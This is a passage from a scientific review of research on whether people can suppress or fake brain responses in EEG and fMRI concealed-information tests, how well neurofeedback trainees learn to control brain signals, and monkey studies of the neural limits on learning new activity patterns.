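He objected that the 2013 comparison was confounded because people had rehearsed the crime by different amounts. In the cooperative block, they deliberately recalled every detail they could, which may have made their P300s larger than those of an ordinary guilty suspect. In no block did they simply do the task while knowing about the burglary. Deliberate recall could therefore have raised the response in one block, suppression could have lowered it in the other, or both. The match between the uncooperative and innocent blocks in the first experiment doesn't settle this, because common probes might produce little extra P300 unless people try to remember something. Bergström and colleagues also warned that cooperative volunteers could make a test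 look better than it would be with real suspects.

This objection doesn't apply to the 2015 study, whose other guilty group had no instructions to recall the theft. For that study, Rosenfeld pointed to the second part of each trial, in which participants decided whether a string of numbers was a target. Targets appeared half the time instead of the usual fifth, which he says made the task more demanding and probably shrank the P300. But both guilty groups did the same task, and the P300 still identified the group without memory instructions well, so the target ratio can't by itself explain the difference between them. Perhaps suppression works only when a demanding task has already weakened the response, in which case examiners could prevent it by using the usual ratio.

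His third objection is that the P300 reduction in the 2015 study appeared only with the baseline-to-peak measure. Rosenfeld prefers the peak-to-peak measure, which he has reported to be 25 to 35 percent more accurate. He also interprets the late negative wave differently. In an earlier experiment, his group compared recordings made with two filter settings and found that the size of this wave correlated at 0.67 with how steeply the P300 returned to baseline. The filter may therefore partly produce the wave, which may also carry extra information about the P300. On either interpretation, the people who suppressed still responded differently to the probe.

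The 2013 results partly support him. In the second experiment, suppression lowered the test's score from 0.84 to 0.69 with the baseline-to-peak measure, but only from 0.83 to 0.76 with the peak-to-peak measure. The smaller drop was not clearly distinguishable from chance. Suppression would probably reduce accuracy less if an examiner used the peak-to-peak measure, though the experiment can't rule out some loss.

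Rosenfeld's group then ran its own experiments with the Complex Trial Protocol. According to his review, two papers from 2017 found that instructions to suppress either had no effect on the P300 or made it larger, both for memories of events and for personal information. The increase may occur because people who are trying not to think about a ring have to watch for the word "ring", which makes the word more significant.

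### Failures with personal memories

A doctoral thesis supervised by Bergström, *An investigation of our ability to control unwanted autobiographical memories* (Satish, 2021), also found that suppression did not beat the test. It followed the three-group design of the 2015 study and tested 58 people. Those in the guilty groups committed a mock crime and described things they had done in their own lives that they considered morally right or wrong. The EEG test had separate blocks for the mock crime, a morally right action and a morally wrong one.

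Before collecting the data, Satish publicly registered the prediction that suppression would reduce the P300 in all three blocks, but less for morally wrong actions. But suppression was not an effective way to beat the test for either personal wrongdoing or the laboratory crime. This result is more convincing because it contradicted the prediction of researchers who had reason to expect suppression to work.

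In 2023, Afzali, Jones and colleagues tested whether people could suppress their responses in Brain Fingerprinting, a commercial version of the three-stimulus test (*Classification accuracy of the event-related potentials-based Brain Fingerprinting*). Brain Fingerprinting scores people by how closely their response to the probes resembles their response to the targets, using the whole recording from 300 to 1,500 milliseconds after each item.

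Sixteen students took the test on memorable events from their own lives, such as a trip abroad, a party or an encounter with the police. The test correctly classified 15 of them as informed and was undecided about the other. Of 15 people who had no knowledge of the events, it cleared 14 and wrongly classified one as informed. The 16 students then returned for a second test. Eight tried to suppress the whole event and the other eight tried to think about a different event, but the test still identified all 16.

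With so few people, this perfect result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 79 percent. The experiment also made hiding recognition difficult. The students had confirmed a list of the probes before the first test and had already completed ten blocks, and the examiner read out reminders, such as "Type of car the group travelled in", before each new block. Afzali and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier test may have strengthened the memories.

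The scoring method may also have hidden an effect of suppression. The targets, which everyone learns beforehand, are also details of the event. A student who suppressed the whole event might have weakened the responses to probes and targets together, leaving them as similar as before. Many students also had scores of 99.9 percent in the first test, so a modest weakening might not have shown up. The experiment is good evidence that suppression didn't beat this test, but weaker evidence that it had no effect on the brain's response.

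### Why the results differ

Personal memories may be harder to suppress than memories made in a laboratory, but this can't be the whole explanation. Satish found that suppression also failed with a mock crime, and people can suppress personal memories in other settings. In the 2022 experiment by Satish and colleagues, 34 students wrote titles for memories of their own right and wrong actions, then saw the titles the next day in a think/no-think task. Behavioural reports and EEG both indicated that the students could avoid retrieving the memories. Unwanted memories intruded less often with practice, although memories of wrongdoing seemed harder to keep out.

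A better explanation may be that the tests record more than one process. Bergström and colleagues suggest that the positive wave in their second experiment combined recollection with a separate response to rare items. People might be able to stop themselves from recalling where they found the watch but still notice that "watch" is an unusual and familiar word. An invented example shows how this could produce the conflicting results. Suppose recollection adds 3 microvolts to the probe response and rarity adds 4. Suppressing recollection completely would reduce the total from

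3 + 4 = 7 microvolts

to 4, which might still be enough to identify the person. If the probes were common and rarity added nothing, the same suppression would reduce the response from 3 microvolts to 0.

This account fits the two 2013 experiments but doesn't easily explain the 2015 result, where the probe was one of seven words and suppression still hid the response to it on the baseline-to-peak measure. The thieves in that study had handled the ring only briefly, so their memories of it may have been weaker. The unusual target ratio could also have contributed, and so could chance, since each group had only 26 people.

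The experiments suggest that people can sometimes reduce the part of the response linked to recollection, but can't rely on this to beat a well-designed test. The null results come from both sides of the dispute and cover two kinds of test. None of these experiments let people see their own P300 while they practised, so the results show what people can do from instructions alone.

### Countermeasures in the scanner

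People can attack fMRI tests in the same two ways, by adding responses or by changing the response to what they recognise. In *Lying in the scanner*, Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2011) had participants hide their knowledge of a familiar date shown among unfamiliar ones. Some learned to make small, secret finger or toe movements when they saw certain irrelevant dates. The researchers used activity in two regions of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to detect the hidden knowledge. They identified 100 percent of the participants without countermeasures but only 33 percent of those with them. Essentially the same countermeasure had worked against the original P300 test, and the slowness of the blood response that fMRI measures did not prevent it from working here.

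Uncapher, Boyd-Meredith and colleagues (2015), in *Goal-directed modulation of neural memory patterns*, came closer to testing suppression. Participants studied photographs of faces and later saw them in the scanner, mixed with new ones. First they reported truthfully which faces they remembered. Then they tried to produce the opposite mental state. For a face they remembered, they concentrated on details they had not noticed before, such as the lighting. For a new face, they thought of someone it reminded them of.

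A decoder could reliably tell remembered faces from new ones when people were truthful, but when they faked, it tended to give the wrong answer. The participants were both weakening the signs of memory for old faces and creating them for new ones, so the reversal doesn't show how well either strategy works alone. If a decoder is consistently wrong when someone fakes, an examiner could reverse its answers, but would need to know who is faking and how well they are doing it.

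A later experiment, reported in *The effect of mental countermeasures on neuroimaging-based concealed information tests* (Hsu, Begliomini and colleagues, 2019), tested purely mental countermeasures and found a weaker effect. The countermeasures generally reduced accuracy, but the reduction was statistically significant only in analyses of selected brain regions, not in the whole-brain analysis, where accuracy was fairly low to begin with. This supports the finding that thoughts alone can interfere with an fMRI test, but not the idea that they always defeat it.

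Hu and colleagues proposed using fMRI to detect people who suppress their memories, because suppression engages the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in deliberate control. An innocent person has no memory of the crime to suppress, so extra activity in this region in response to the probe would be suspicious. But someone who suppresses throughout the test may keep the region active during every item. Subtracting the response to the irrelevant items from the response to the probe would then remove most of the evidence.

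## How well do people learn to control brain activity they can see?

Neurofeedback trainees can follow a measure of their own brain activity as they try to change it, unlike the people who tried to suppress their P300. Roughly half to four-fifths of trainees learn to move the measure in the intended direction, depending on the signal and how researchers define success. But some trainees who get fake feedback also meet simple definitions of success, so these rates probably overstate how many people learn from the feedback.

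### Inside a training session

Wang, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *A double‐blind randomized controlled trial of personalized upper‐alpha neurofeedback in children*, trained children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and their procedure is a clear example of how neurofeedback works. Researchers group EEG rhythms by frequency: theta is about 4 to 8 cycles per second (hertz), alpha about 8 to 13 and beta about 13 to 30. The strength of a rhythm is called its power. The children had to strengthen the upper part of their alpha rhythm relative to slower activity, in five steps:

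1. *Recording.* An electrode towards the back of the head measured the voltage 500 times a second. The child first rested for 30 seconds to provide a baseline.
2. *Feature extraction.* Software took the latest four seconds of EEG, removed what it recognised as artefacts, and calculated the power in two bands set around the child's own alpha peak. For a child with a peak at 9 hertz, the upper band ran from 9 to 11 hertz and the lower band from 3 to 8. The software then divided the upper power by the lower power.
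3. *Threshold.* The child's ratio at rest set the first threshold for a reward.
4. *Display.* A cartoon plane flew forward when the ratio rose, and flew faster when the ratio was higher. The software updated the feedback every two seconds.
5. *Reward.* When the plane had crossed the screen, the child moved up a level and the software reset the threshold to suit their performance on the previous one.

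Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child at rest has 10 units of power in the upper band and 20 in the lower, giving a ratio of 0.5. Raising the upper band to 12 gives

12 / 20 = 0.6,

and the plane moves. Lowering the lower band from 20 to about 17 would work just as well, so a child could succeed without strengthening their alpha rhythm at all.

Each session had three or four runs of eight to ten minutes, and the children came twice a week for four weeks. Other experiments use the same steps with different timing. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Bidirectional Control of Beta Oscillatory Power* (2024), Anil, Ganis and colleagues analysed the last half-second of EEG four times a second and used the result to move a yellow bar left or right. Feedback from fMRI is much slower. In *The Impact of Visual Feedback Design on Self-Regulation Performance and Learning* (Baecke, Lützkendorf and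 Bernarding, 2026), the scanner took an image every two seconds and the computers needed another 0.8 seconds to process it, on top of the lag in the blood response.

### What sham feedback can rule out

A trainee's brain activity may change for reasons unrelated to the feedback, such as getting used to the laboratory, growing tired, or concentrating harder because a trainer praises them. To account for this, researchers give a comparison group sham feedback, which provides the same experience with a display that doesn't follow their own target signal. In the trial by Wang and colleagues, the sham group saw a plane whose forward movement was controlled by a recording from another child. Parents guessed their child's group correctly in 27 of 48 cases and staff in 29 of 48, neither reliably better than chance.

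Anil and colleagues asked 17 adults to lower the beta power over their motor cortex on some trials and raise it on others. Each had one session with real feedback and one with sham feedback, in which their own earlier EEG moved the bar. With real feedback, all 17 reliably lowered their beta power. But it also fell when they were trying to raise it, and with sham feedback it fell whichever they were trying to do. If the researchers had only asked people to lower it and had not included a sham session, they could have reported a success rate of 100 percent.

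The fall in beta power probably came from the task. The yellow bar also warned participants to get ready to press a button, and beta power over the motor cortex normally drops as people prepare to move. With real feedback, 11 of the 17 said moving the bar in the "lower" direction was easy, perhaps because their beta power was falling anyway. Asking for changes in both directions, as Miller and DiCara did with their rats, can reveal this kind of drift even without a sham condition.

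When real feedback works better than sham, the connection between the signal and the display must have made a difference, but it's still unclear what the trainees learned to do. Suppose relaxing the jaw improves the score by removing some muscle activity from the EEG. Only trainees with real feedback can discover this, because only their display responds to what they do, so they would do better than the sham group even if nobody had learned to control their brain activity.

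Sham feedback can also put people at a disadvantage, because a display that doesn't respond to their efforts may discourage them. In *Aesthetics, illusion of success and age interactions*, Naas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2025) gave 24 people only sham feedback that made them seem to succeed in some conditions and fail in others. Apparent success affected their motivation, how demanding they found the task, and the strength of part of their alpha rhythm, a common training target. If a real-feedback group sees more success than a sham group, some of the difference in their EEG might come from that experience.

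One solution is to replay a successful trainee's display to someone in the sham group, so that both see the same amount of success. Meissner and colleagues did this in their pupil experiment. However, the person in the sham group may still notice that they have no influence over the display. *Music in the loop* (Sayal, Direito and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have not agreed on the best control condition, and that the right choice depends on which explanation they want to exclude.

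### From broad rhythms to single neurons

*Multimodal Neuroimaging Predictors of Learning Performance of Sensorimotor Rhythm Up-Regulation Neurofeedback* dates the first attempts at EEG neurofeedback to the 1960s. That decade, the psychologist Joe Kamiya reported that people could learn to produce more or fewer alpha waves when a tone signaled whether the waves were present. Another popular target is the sensorimotor rhythm, at 12 to 15 hertz, which researchers associate with relaxed alertness. Both targets are imprecise because a rhythm recorded at the scalp combines the activity of a huge number of neurons.

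Alpha training probably worked partly because trainees learned to stop doing things that weakened their alpha, such as looking around. Alpha is usually strong when people close their eyes and weak when they look at something. In 1973, Paskewitz and Orne found that people given alpha feedback in total darkness did not raise their alpha above its starting level, although alpha did rise during training in a lit room.

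*Slow cortical potentials* are shifts in the EEG voltage that last from about half a second to several seconds. In 1999, Niels Birbaumer and colleagues reported that two people almost completely paralysed by motor neurone disease had learned to control these shifts well enough to write. A computer offered half of the alphabet, and the patient made one kind of shift to select it or another to reject it. The computer then split the chosen half again, until one letter remained. With 32 characters, this takes five correct choices in a row. If each choice were right 75 percent of the time, the chance of getting all five right would be

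0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.24,

so the patients needed a way to go back and correct mistakes. They trained for months and wrote only about two characters a minute. Still, this is better evidence of voluntary control than a rising average, because drowsiness or drift can't spell out a message.

Real-time fMRI lets researchers choose a region inside the brain and show trainees its activity, often drawn as a thermometer. Baecke and colleagues found each person's hand area by having them tap their fingers in the scanner. The region averaged about 10 cubic centimetres, which is precise compared with EEG but still contains a vast number of neurons. During training, the nine participants kept tapping and adjusted their speed and force to reach a weak, medium or strong level of activity. The experiment therefore tested the display and equipment, not whether people can control a region by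 thought alone. In other fMRI experiments, trainees lie still and use imagery, attention or emotion.

Single neurons are the most precise target. In 1969, Eberhard Fetz gave monkeys food when a neuron in their motor cortex fired quickly, usually with a sound or a meter showing them the firing rate. After several training sessions, the monkeys could raise the rate of a newly found neuron by 50 to 500 percent. A monkey can make such a neuron fire by moving, so in 1971 Fetz and Finocchio rewarded monkeys for activating the neuron while keeping their muscles relaxed. The monkeys learned to do this too.

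Cerf and colleagues (2010) showed something similar in 12 people with epilepsy, whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. The researchers looked for neurons that responded to particular pictures, such as a photograph of a film star. They then superimposed two of these pictures and used the neurons' firing to control which became clearer. Patients made the requested picture clearer in 69 percent of trials, often at the first attempt. This quick success suggests that they were mostly using their existing ability to think about a particular person or thing, rather than learning a new skill. The researchers had also picked neurons likely to respond to such thoughts.

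### How many people learn?

Alkoby, Abu-Rmileh and colleagues, in *Can We Predict Who Will Respond to Neurofeedback?*, reviewed research on trainees who fail to gain control, often called non-responders. Later papers cite the review for a non-responder rate of 16 to 57 percent and for an average of about 38 percent. *Validation of eyes-closed resting alpha amplitude predicting neurofeedback learning* says that 50 to 80 percent of trainees respond. These figures are uncertain because many studies don't report how much individuals differed, as Alkoby and colleagues warn, and because studies define control differently.

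The trial by Wang and colleagues shows how much the definition of a learner matters. They called a child a learner if the target ratio was higher in the last session than in the first. By this rule, 21 of 26 children with real feedback learned (81 percent), and so did 8 of 22 with sham feedback (36 percent). The sham group could not have learned from the plane, since its forward movement had nothing to do with their EEG. But if a child's ratio drifts up and down without any learning, it will still be higher in the last session than in the first about half the time.

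If the same 36 percent of the real-feedback group would have qualified without real feedback, that accounts for about 9 of the 26 children:

0.36 × 26 ≈ 9.

The feedback would then explain the learning of only about 12 of the 21 learners, and nobody could identify which 12. The groups were also small, so the 44-percentage-point difference between them has a rough 95 percent confidence interval of about 19 to 70 points.

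The feedback had an effect in this trial. The target ratio rose by an average of 26 percent within a training run in the real group and 6 percent in the sham group, and the real group also gained more over the eight sessions. But the label "learner" is misleading because it covers both tiny and large increases. A better definition would require an improvement larger than the person's normal day-to-day variation in the signal, or larger than almost anyone in a sham group achieves.

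Kuznetsova, de Beus and colleagues (2026) used a stricter definition of learning in *Learning in Neurofeedback is Heterogenous and Does Not Guarantee ADHD Symptom Improvement*. They reanalysed a double-blind trial in which children with ADHD tried to lower their ratio of theta to beta power. The analysis included 58 children with real feedback and 42 with sham feedback who had completed all 38 sessions. To count as a "perfect learner", a child had to improve from the start of training to the end, become less variable, and tend to improve within sessions. Thirteen children with real feedback (22 percent) met this standard, as did seven with sham feedback (17 percent).

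Kuznetsova and colleagues sorted children into eight profiles, leaving out those whose results were too close to call. Four of the profiles involve a clear improvement over the whole course of training. Together they include 26 of the 36 classified children in the real group and 17 of the 32 in the sham group. The researchers suggest that children in the sham group may have improved because concentrating on the game changed their EEG slightly. Another likely reason is that the trial only admitted children whose ratio was high to begin with. Some would have been measured on an unusually high day, and their ratio would tend to fall afterwards whatever they did.

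The two groups differed more clearly on theta power alone, with 12 perfect learners among the children given real feedback and 2 among those given sham. On beta power, each group had three perfect learners. Real feedback therefore seems to have helped some children reduce theta, but this would have been hard to see from the ratio alone.

Researchers can't yet tell in advance who will learn. *Can we predict real‐time fMRI neurofeedback learning success from pretraining brain activity?* pooled data from varied fMRI studies and found no brain measure that predicted success across them. *Evaluation of Neurofeedback Learning in Patients with ADHD* lists some possible predictors from small EEG studies, including the frequency of a person's resting alpha rhythm, and notes that people's beliefs about whether they can gain control may contribute to failure. Someone who fails with one signal or strategy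 might succeed with another, so "non-responder" describes the result of a course of training, not necessarily a permanent trait.

### Which kinds of training work best?

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the relationships between real-time neurofeedback training parameters* (Galang, Velásquez and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 55 groups of healthy adults in 39 articles. After removing one outlier, the researchers found that the target signal moved in the intended direction by an average of 0.34 standard deviations in studies that compared the first and last training sessions. This is a modest improvement, since an average last session would rank above about 63 percent of first sessions.

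The table shows the features of training that went with larger or smaller changes.

| Feature of training | Groups | Average change in standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| EEG | 25 | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) |
| fMRI | 9 | 0.19 (0.10 to 0.28) |
| Sensorimotor rhythm | 8 | 0.66 (0.33 to 0.98) |
| Alpha rhythm | 9 | 0.18 (−0.04 to 0.41) |
| Game, animation or other complex display | 14 | 0.50 (0.29 to 0.71) |
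| Simple picture with sound | 4 | 0.59 (−0.01 to 1.19) |
| Simple picture, such as a bar | 15 | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.25) |
| No rehearsal before training | 24 | 0.39 (0.25 to 0.54) |
| Rehearsal before training | 10 | 0.20 (0.05 to 0.35) |

Groups that trained longer in total also tended to show larger changes, but training time explained only about 13 percent of the variation between groups, and the relationship was significant only when the outlier was excluded. Neither telling people which strategy to use nor offering extra rewards such as money made a detectable difference.

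The evidence for most of these patterns is weak. Each research team chose its own type of display, so groups that played a game may also have differed in their target rhythm, equipment or training time. Several categories contain few groups. Galang and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in the comparison of first and last sessions, so studies with disappointing results may be missing.

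The rehearsal result may simply come from how the researchers measured learning. People who practise beforehand may start the first session at a higher level, which leaves them less room to improve by the last one. An earlier analysis of fMRI studies, which counted how often people succeeded, found that rehearsal predicted *better* performance.

A more basic problem is that the meta-analysis compared trainees with themselves, without subtracting the change in a sham group. In the experiment by Anil and colleagues, beta power fell in every condition. If the aim had been to lower beta power, this kind of comparison would have counted that fall as successful training. The average of 0.34 therefore includes drift, habituation and the effects of concentrating, as well as whatever people learned from the feedback.

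### What else could move the signal?

Muscle activity is the most obvious alternative explanation in EEG training, because its signal overlaps with beta and a trainee could raise their beta score by tensing slightly. In both ADHD trials, children in the real and sham groups received genuine feedback on their muscle activity, so learning to relax is less likely to explain the differences between the groups, though muscle activity that the sensors missed still could. In the trial that Kuznetsova and colleagues reanalysed, trainers also coached the children to relax their faces, adjust their posture and pace their breathing.

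Eye movements and blinks can affect theta and slow cortical potentials. Researchers can filter these effects out, but someone may also produce more alpha by letting their gaze go out of focus, and filtering won't remove that alpha because it comes from their brain.

Breathing is a particular problem for fMRI because holding one's breath raises carbon dioxide in the blood, which widens the blood vessels and increases the signal across much of the brain. A trainee could discover this by accident and make the thermometer rise without changing the target region's activity in the intended way. Researchers can guard against this by recording breathing, or by subtracting the signal of a second region that the training isn't supposed to affect. Baecke and colleagues did not correct their real-time signal for heartbeat or breathing.

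Drowsiness changes the EEG too. As people get sleepy, theta tends to rise and alpha tends to break up, so a bored trainee may move towards one training target and away from another. A sham group should also get sleepy, but perhaps not equally, because a display that doesn't respond to them may be more boring. Motivation and expectation cause the same problem.

A neuroscientist who wants to know whether people can voluntarily control a brain region has to rule out these alternatives. As with heart rate, they matter less to someone who only wants to fake the signal, if nobody is checking for them.

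### Does control last when the display goes away?

To find out whether people still need the display, researchers use *transfer* runs, in which trainees try to control the signal without feedback. Baecke and colleagues mixed such trials into their experiment. Participants reached the requested level of activity in 42.6 percent of trials without feedback and 46.9 percent with the thermometer. The difference is small, but nine participants are too few to show that the display didn't help. Performance improved between the first and second run only with the thermometer, by 14.8 percentage points. People can also feel how fast and hard they are tapping, whereas a trainee who controls a rhythm by thought may have no comparable cue.

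Across the studies in the meta-analysis that measured resting brain activity before and after training, the average change was 0.26 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.50. Longer training did not lead to larger changes at rest. Unlike a transfer run, a resting measurement doesn't test whether people can control a rhythm on request. Someone may be able to raise it when asked and then let it return to normal.

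There is very little evidence on whether control lasts for months. Galang and colleagues found too few studies that had retested people later to analyse this. Wang and colleagues followed the children for six months, but only with questionnaires, so their results don't show whether the children could still control the ratio.

### Controlling the signal is not the same as getting better

When clinics use neurofeedback as a treatment, an improvement in patients' symptoms doesn't prove that they learned to control their brain activity. In the ADHD trial by Wang and colleagues, parent-reported symptoms fell by 0.88 standard deviations after training with real feedback and by 1.26 after sham feedback. The change in symptom scores did not differ reliably between the groups, although their EEG results did. Parents may have expected an improvement, and both groups had spent eight sessions sitting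 still and concentrating while an adult encouraged them.

Unchanged symptoms also don't show that patients failed to learn to control the signal. The signal may not cause the symptoms, or patients may not use what they learned outside the clinic. In Kuznetsova and colleagues' analysis, no measure of EEG learning reliably predicted which children's symptoms improved during the training, but children who were better at staying in their seats during the sessions tended to improve more.

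## What limits the brain patterns a person can learn to produce?

Some neurofeedback trainees never gain control of the signal, possibly because it rises only with a pattern of activity that their brain doesn't readily produce. Researchers have tested this idea in monkeys by changing the decoder and observing whether the animals could adapt. Within an hour or two, the monkeys could usually learn a decoder that relied on their existing patterns of joint activity, but mostly not one that required new patterns. After several days of practice, they began to produce new patterns too.

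### What a decoder reads

A recording of brain activity can be drawn as a point in a space with one axis for each signal, so three electrodes need three axes and ninety need ninety. A simple linear decoder reads one direction in this space. It multiplies each signal by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃,

where x is the list of signals and w is the list of weights. The score changes when the point moves along the decoder's direction and stays the same when the point moves at right angles to it.

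A person can't produce every combination of neural signals, because neurons share inputs and excite or inhibit one another, so their activity tends to rise and fall together in characteristic ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that signals 1 and 2 are always equal and signal 3 varies independently. Plotted in three dimensions, every recording lies on a plane. At rest the signals are (5, 5, 3), and with some mental effort the person can raise the first two to 9.

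Decoder A has the weights (1, 1, 0). Its score goes from

5 + 5 = 10

at rest to

9 + 9 = 18

with effort, and the person can raise it as far as they can raise the two signals.

Decoder B has the weights (1, −1, 0). Its score is

5 − 5 = 0

at rest and

9 − 9 = 0

with effort. Real signals would not match exactly, so the effort might produce (9.2, 8.9, 3) and a score of 0.3. The brain activity has changed as much as before, but the score has hardly moved. The weights in B are as large as those in A, so B is no less sensitive. It reads the difference between two signals that the person can't separate.

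Many decoders fall between these two. A decoder with the weights (1, 0, 0) uses only signal 1, and its score goes from 5 to 9, because the person can raise signal 1 as long as signal 2 rises with it. In general, a person can change the score only through the component of the weights that lies in the plane.

Mental effort couldn't affect a decoder with no such part, but the decoder would also be useless, because the brain's natural responses to an error or a familiar face lie in the plane too and it couldn't detect them. Any working decoder must read a direction in which brain activity already varies. This doesn't make every working decoder easy to fake, because the plane contains all the patterns that occur, including those a person can't produce at will. For example, the P300 response to a stolen ring lies in the plane, yet people have trouble suppressing it.

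### Giving monkeys a new decoder

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, measured this limit in two rhesus monkeys. Each had an array of 96 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls the arm, and 85 to 91 gave usable signals on any given day. The monkeys sat with their arms loosely restrained and used their brain activity to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets. They earned juice if they reached the target within 7.5 seconds.

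Every day began with about 80 trials in which the researchers recorded how the signals normally varied together. They summarised this variation with ten patterns of joint activity, which span a space they called the *intrinsic manifold*. This space corresponds to the plane in the example, but has ten dimensions instead of two. The decoder measured how strongly each of the ten patterns was present, then converted those ten numbers into the cursor's horizontal and vertical speed.

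After the monkeys had used this decoder for a few hundred trials, the researchers switched to a new one without warning. They made the new decoders in two ways:

- A *within-manifold* change shuffled the ten patterns before the second step. A pattern that used to push the cursor up might now push it left, but the monkey could still control the cursor with its usual patterns.
- An *outside-manifold* change shuffled the individual signals before the first step. To control the cursor well, the monkey had to make neurons rise and fall together in new combinations.

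Each monkey had 400 or 600 trials to adapt. Sadtler and colleagues scored learning from 0 (no recovery from the initial drop in performance) to 1 (full recovery). They analysed 42 sessions with within-manifold changes and 54 with outside-manifold changes. The monkeys regained good control after within-manifold changes but mostly still performed poorly after outside-manifold ones. The difference was statistically significant in each animal.

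The monkeys' later performance with the original decoder supports this result. After a within-manifold session, they were briefly worse at using it, much as people briefly misreach after taking off glasses that shift their view. They showed no such drop after an outside-manifold session, which suggests that they had learned little that they then had to unlearn.

The outside-manifold decoders might have been harder for some other reason, so the researchers chose new decoders that made the two kinds comparable. Both kinds reduced performance by a similar amount at first, lay at similar angles to the original decoder, and required similar changes in the activity of individual neurons. For one monkey, the researchers also equalised the number of possible decoders of each kind. The monkeys hardly moved their hands in either condition.

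The researchers chose ten dimensions partly for convenience. Their estimates of the best number for each day ranged from 4 to 16 and averaged about 10. But on 78 of 88 days, ten dimensions described the activity about as well as the best number did, so the result probably doesn't depend on the exact number.

### Old patterns for new purposes

The monkeys could have adapted to a within-manifold change by producing new patterns inside the manifold or by using their old patterns differently. In *Learning by neural reassociation*, Golub, Sadtler and colleagues (2018) compared these possibilities in 48 experiments with three monkeys, two from the earlier work. They predicted the activity they would see if the animals found the best patterns for the new decoder, strengthened or weakened activity along each dimension to compensate for the change, or kept the same patterns and attached them to different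 movements.

The recordings matched the third prediction. The whole set of patterns was almost the same before and after learning, but a pattern once used to move the cursor right might now be used to move it up. Similarly, someone typing on a keyboard with rearranged letters presses the same keys to spell different words.

Learning in this way doesn't fully restore the monkeys' speed. In one session, a monkey reached every target with the original decoder, taking 0.88 seconds on average. When the decoder changed, its success rate fell to 18 percent. The rate later recovered to 100 percent, but the monkey still took 1.88 seconds, more than twice as long as at the start. New patterns within the manifold could have moved the cursor faster, but the monkeys mostly didn't find them. Golub and colleagues did see a weak sign of such patterns, as monkeys tended to improve slightly more in sessions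 where their activity spread further along the new decoder's directions.

Faking a memory can work in the same way. The participants who misled the fMRI decoder in Uncapher and colleagues' experiment probably didn't need new brain patterns, because noticing something new and remembering someone are ordinary mental states. They only had to produce these states at the wrong moments. Someone trying to change a decoder's score may therefore only need to find a familiar thought whose brain pattern resembles the target, which is much easier than training neurons to combine in new ways.

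### What days of practice can add

A session of one or two hours is too short to show that a pattern is untrainable. Sadtler and colleagues suspected that outside-manifold changes require the slower learning people use to acquire a skill, and that several days of practice might help.

In 2019, Emily Oby and other members of the same group reported that monkeys learned to produce new patterns of brain activity, and gained control of the cursor, over several days of practice with decoders that rewarded those patterns. The researchers could tell that the new patterns caused the improvement because the decoder alone moved the cursor, and they had set its weights themselves. Brain activity also changes when someone practices an ordinary skill such as playing the piano, but nobody knows exactly how each change affects the fingers.

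Animals in another long experiment learned in two stages. Over several hundred trials on the first day, they corrected the direction of their movements through changes shared by all the recorded neurons. Over the following weeks and tens of thousands of trials, they became more efficient through changes specific to individual neurons. Most people in experiments on faking have had far less practice. For example, the trainees who learned to control their pupils made 180 attempts in total.

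Training can also change the brain activity used later for a familiar task. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) had monkeys learn a new decoder and then return to a familiar one. The monkeys used the familiar decoder as well as before, but their activity remained better suited to the new decoder than it had been before they learned it. The researchers call this a "memory trace".

The earlier example shows how this is possible. Decoder A ignores signal 3, so it gives the recordings (9, 9, 3) and (9, 9, 11) the same score of 18. If training with another decoder had raised signal 3, A's score would not have shown it. When a brain has many signals and a decoder reads only one or two directions, many such changes can occur without affecting the score.

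### Running a sequence backwards

Brain activity also has an order in time. While a monkey moves a cursor from one target to another, its activity might pass through pattern P, then Q, then R. The animal can produce all three, but it may not be able to produce them in the order R, Q, P.

In *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025), Oby and her collaborators recorded the natural sequence of activity patterns in monkeys' motor cortex, then challenged the animals to change it, including by producing it in reverse. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the researchers work, the monkeys could see on a screen how to depart from the sequence and were offered a reward for doing so, but they still couldn't. Feedback and motivation weren't enough in this case, even though the monkeys could produce each pattern on its own.

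Orsborn (2025) concludes in a commentary on this work, *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, that the time course of neural activity "cannot change rapidly". This wording leaves open whether weeks of training could change it, as days of training did for patterns outside the manifold.

Many EEG decoders depend on how a signal changes over time. A decoder for ErrPs, for instance, looks for a particular sequence of peaks and troughs. If human brains have similar limits, people might be unable to reorder that sequence. But they might not need to, because they could trigger it with a different event, as people did with secret toe movements in the P300 tests.

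### From monkey neurons to human recordings

Sadtler, Golub, Oby and their colleagues all recorded from electrodes implanted in monkey motor cortex, where each electrode picks up one or a few neurons. Motor cortex normally controls movement, so its activity may be easier to change deliberately than activity in regions involved in memory or in noticing errors. In EEG, neighbouring electrodes record much of the same activity, so some patterns across the scalp may be physically impossible, however flexible the neurons are.

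The closest EEG evidence comes from Iwama, Zhang and Ushiba (2022), in *De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns*. They recorded EEG from the whole head while people learned to control a brain-computer interface, and reduced the recordings to a few dimensions based on how the brain's rhythms were synchronised. Learning changed the shape of the resulting manifold, which fits the idea that people can extend their usual range of patterns. But the study did not test whether people could learn one kind of decoder and not another, so it is less direct evidence of a limit.

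Two case studies of paralysed people with implanted electrodes suggest different answers. *Stability of motor representations after paralysis* describes a woman who used a decoder that recognised which finger she was trying to move. Some fingers produced similar patterns, so the decoder confused them. She seemed to know which ones, yet over several weeks the patterns changed very little and became no easier to tell apart. She saw only whether each attempt had worked, after a delay, and the researchers never altered the decoder to force her to adapt. Continuous feedback might have produced more learning.

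In *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, another participant practised typing through an implant for several weeks. Typing became faster while the decoder's accuracy stayed the same. The participant's brain activity also came to vary over a smaller range, and a smaller range was associated with faster typing. In this case, practice seems to have made existing patterns more consistent, which helps someone trying to produce a pattern reliably.

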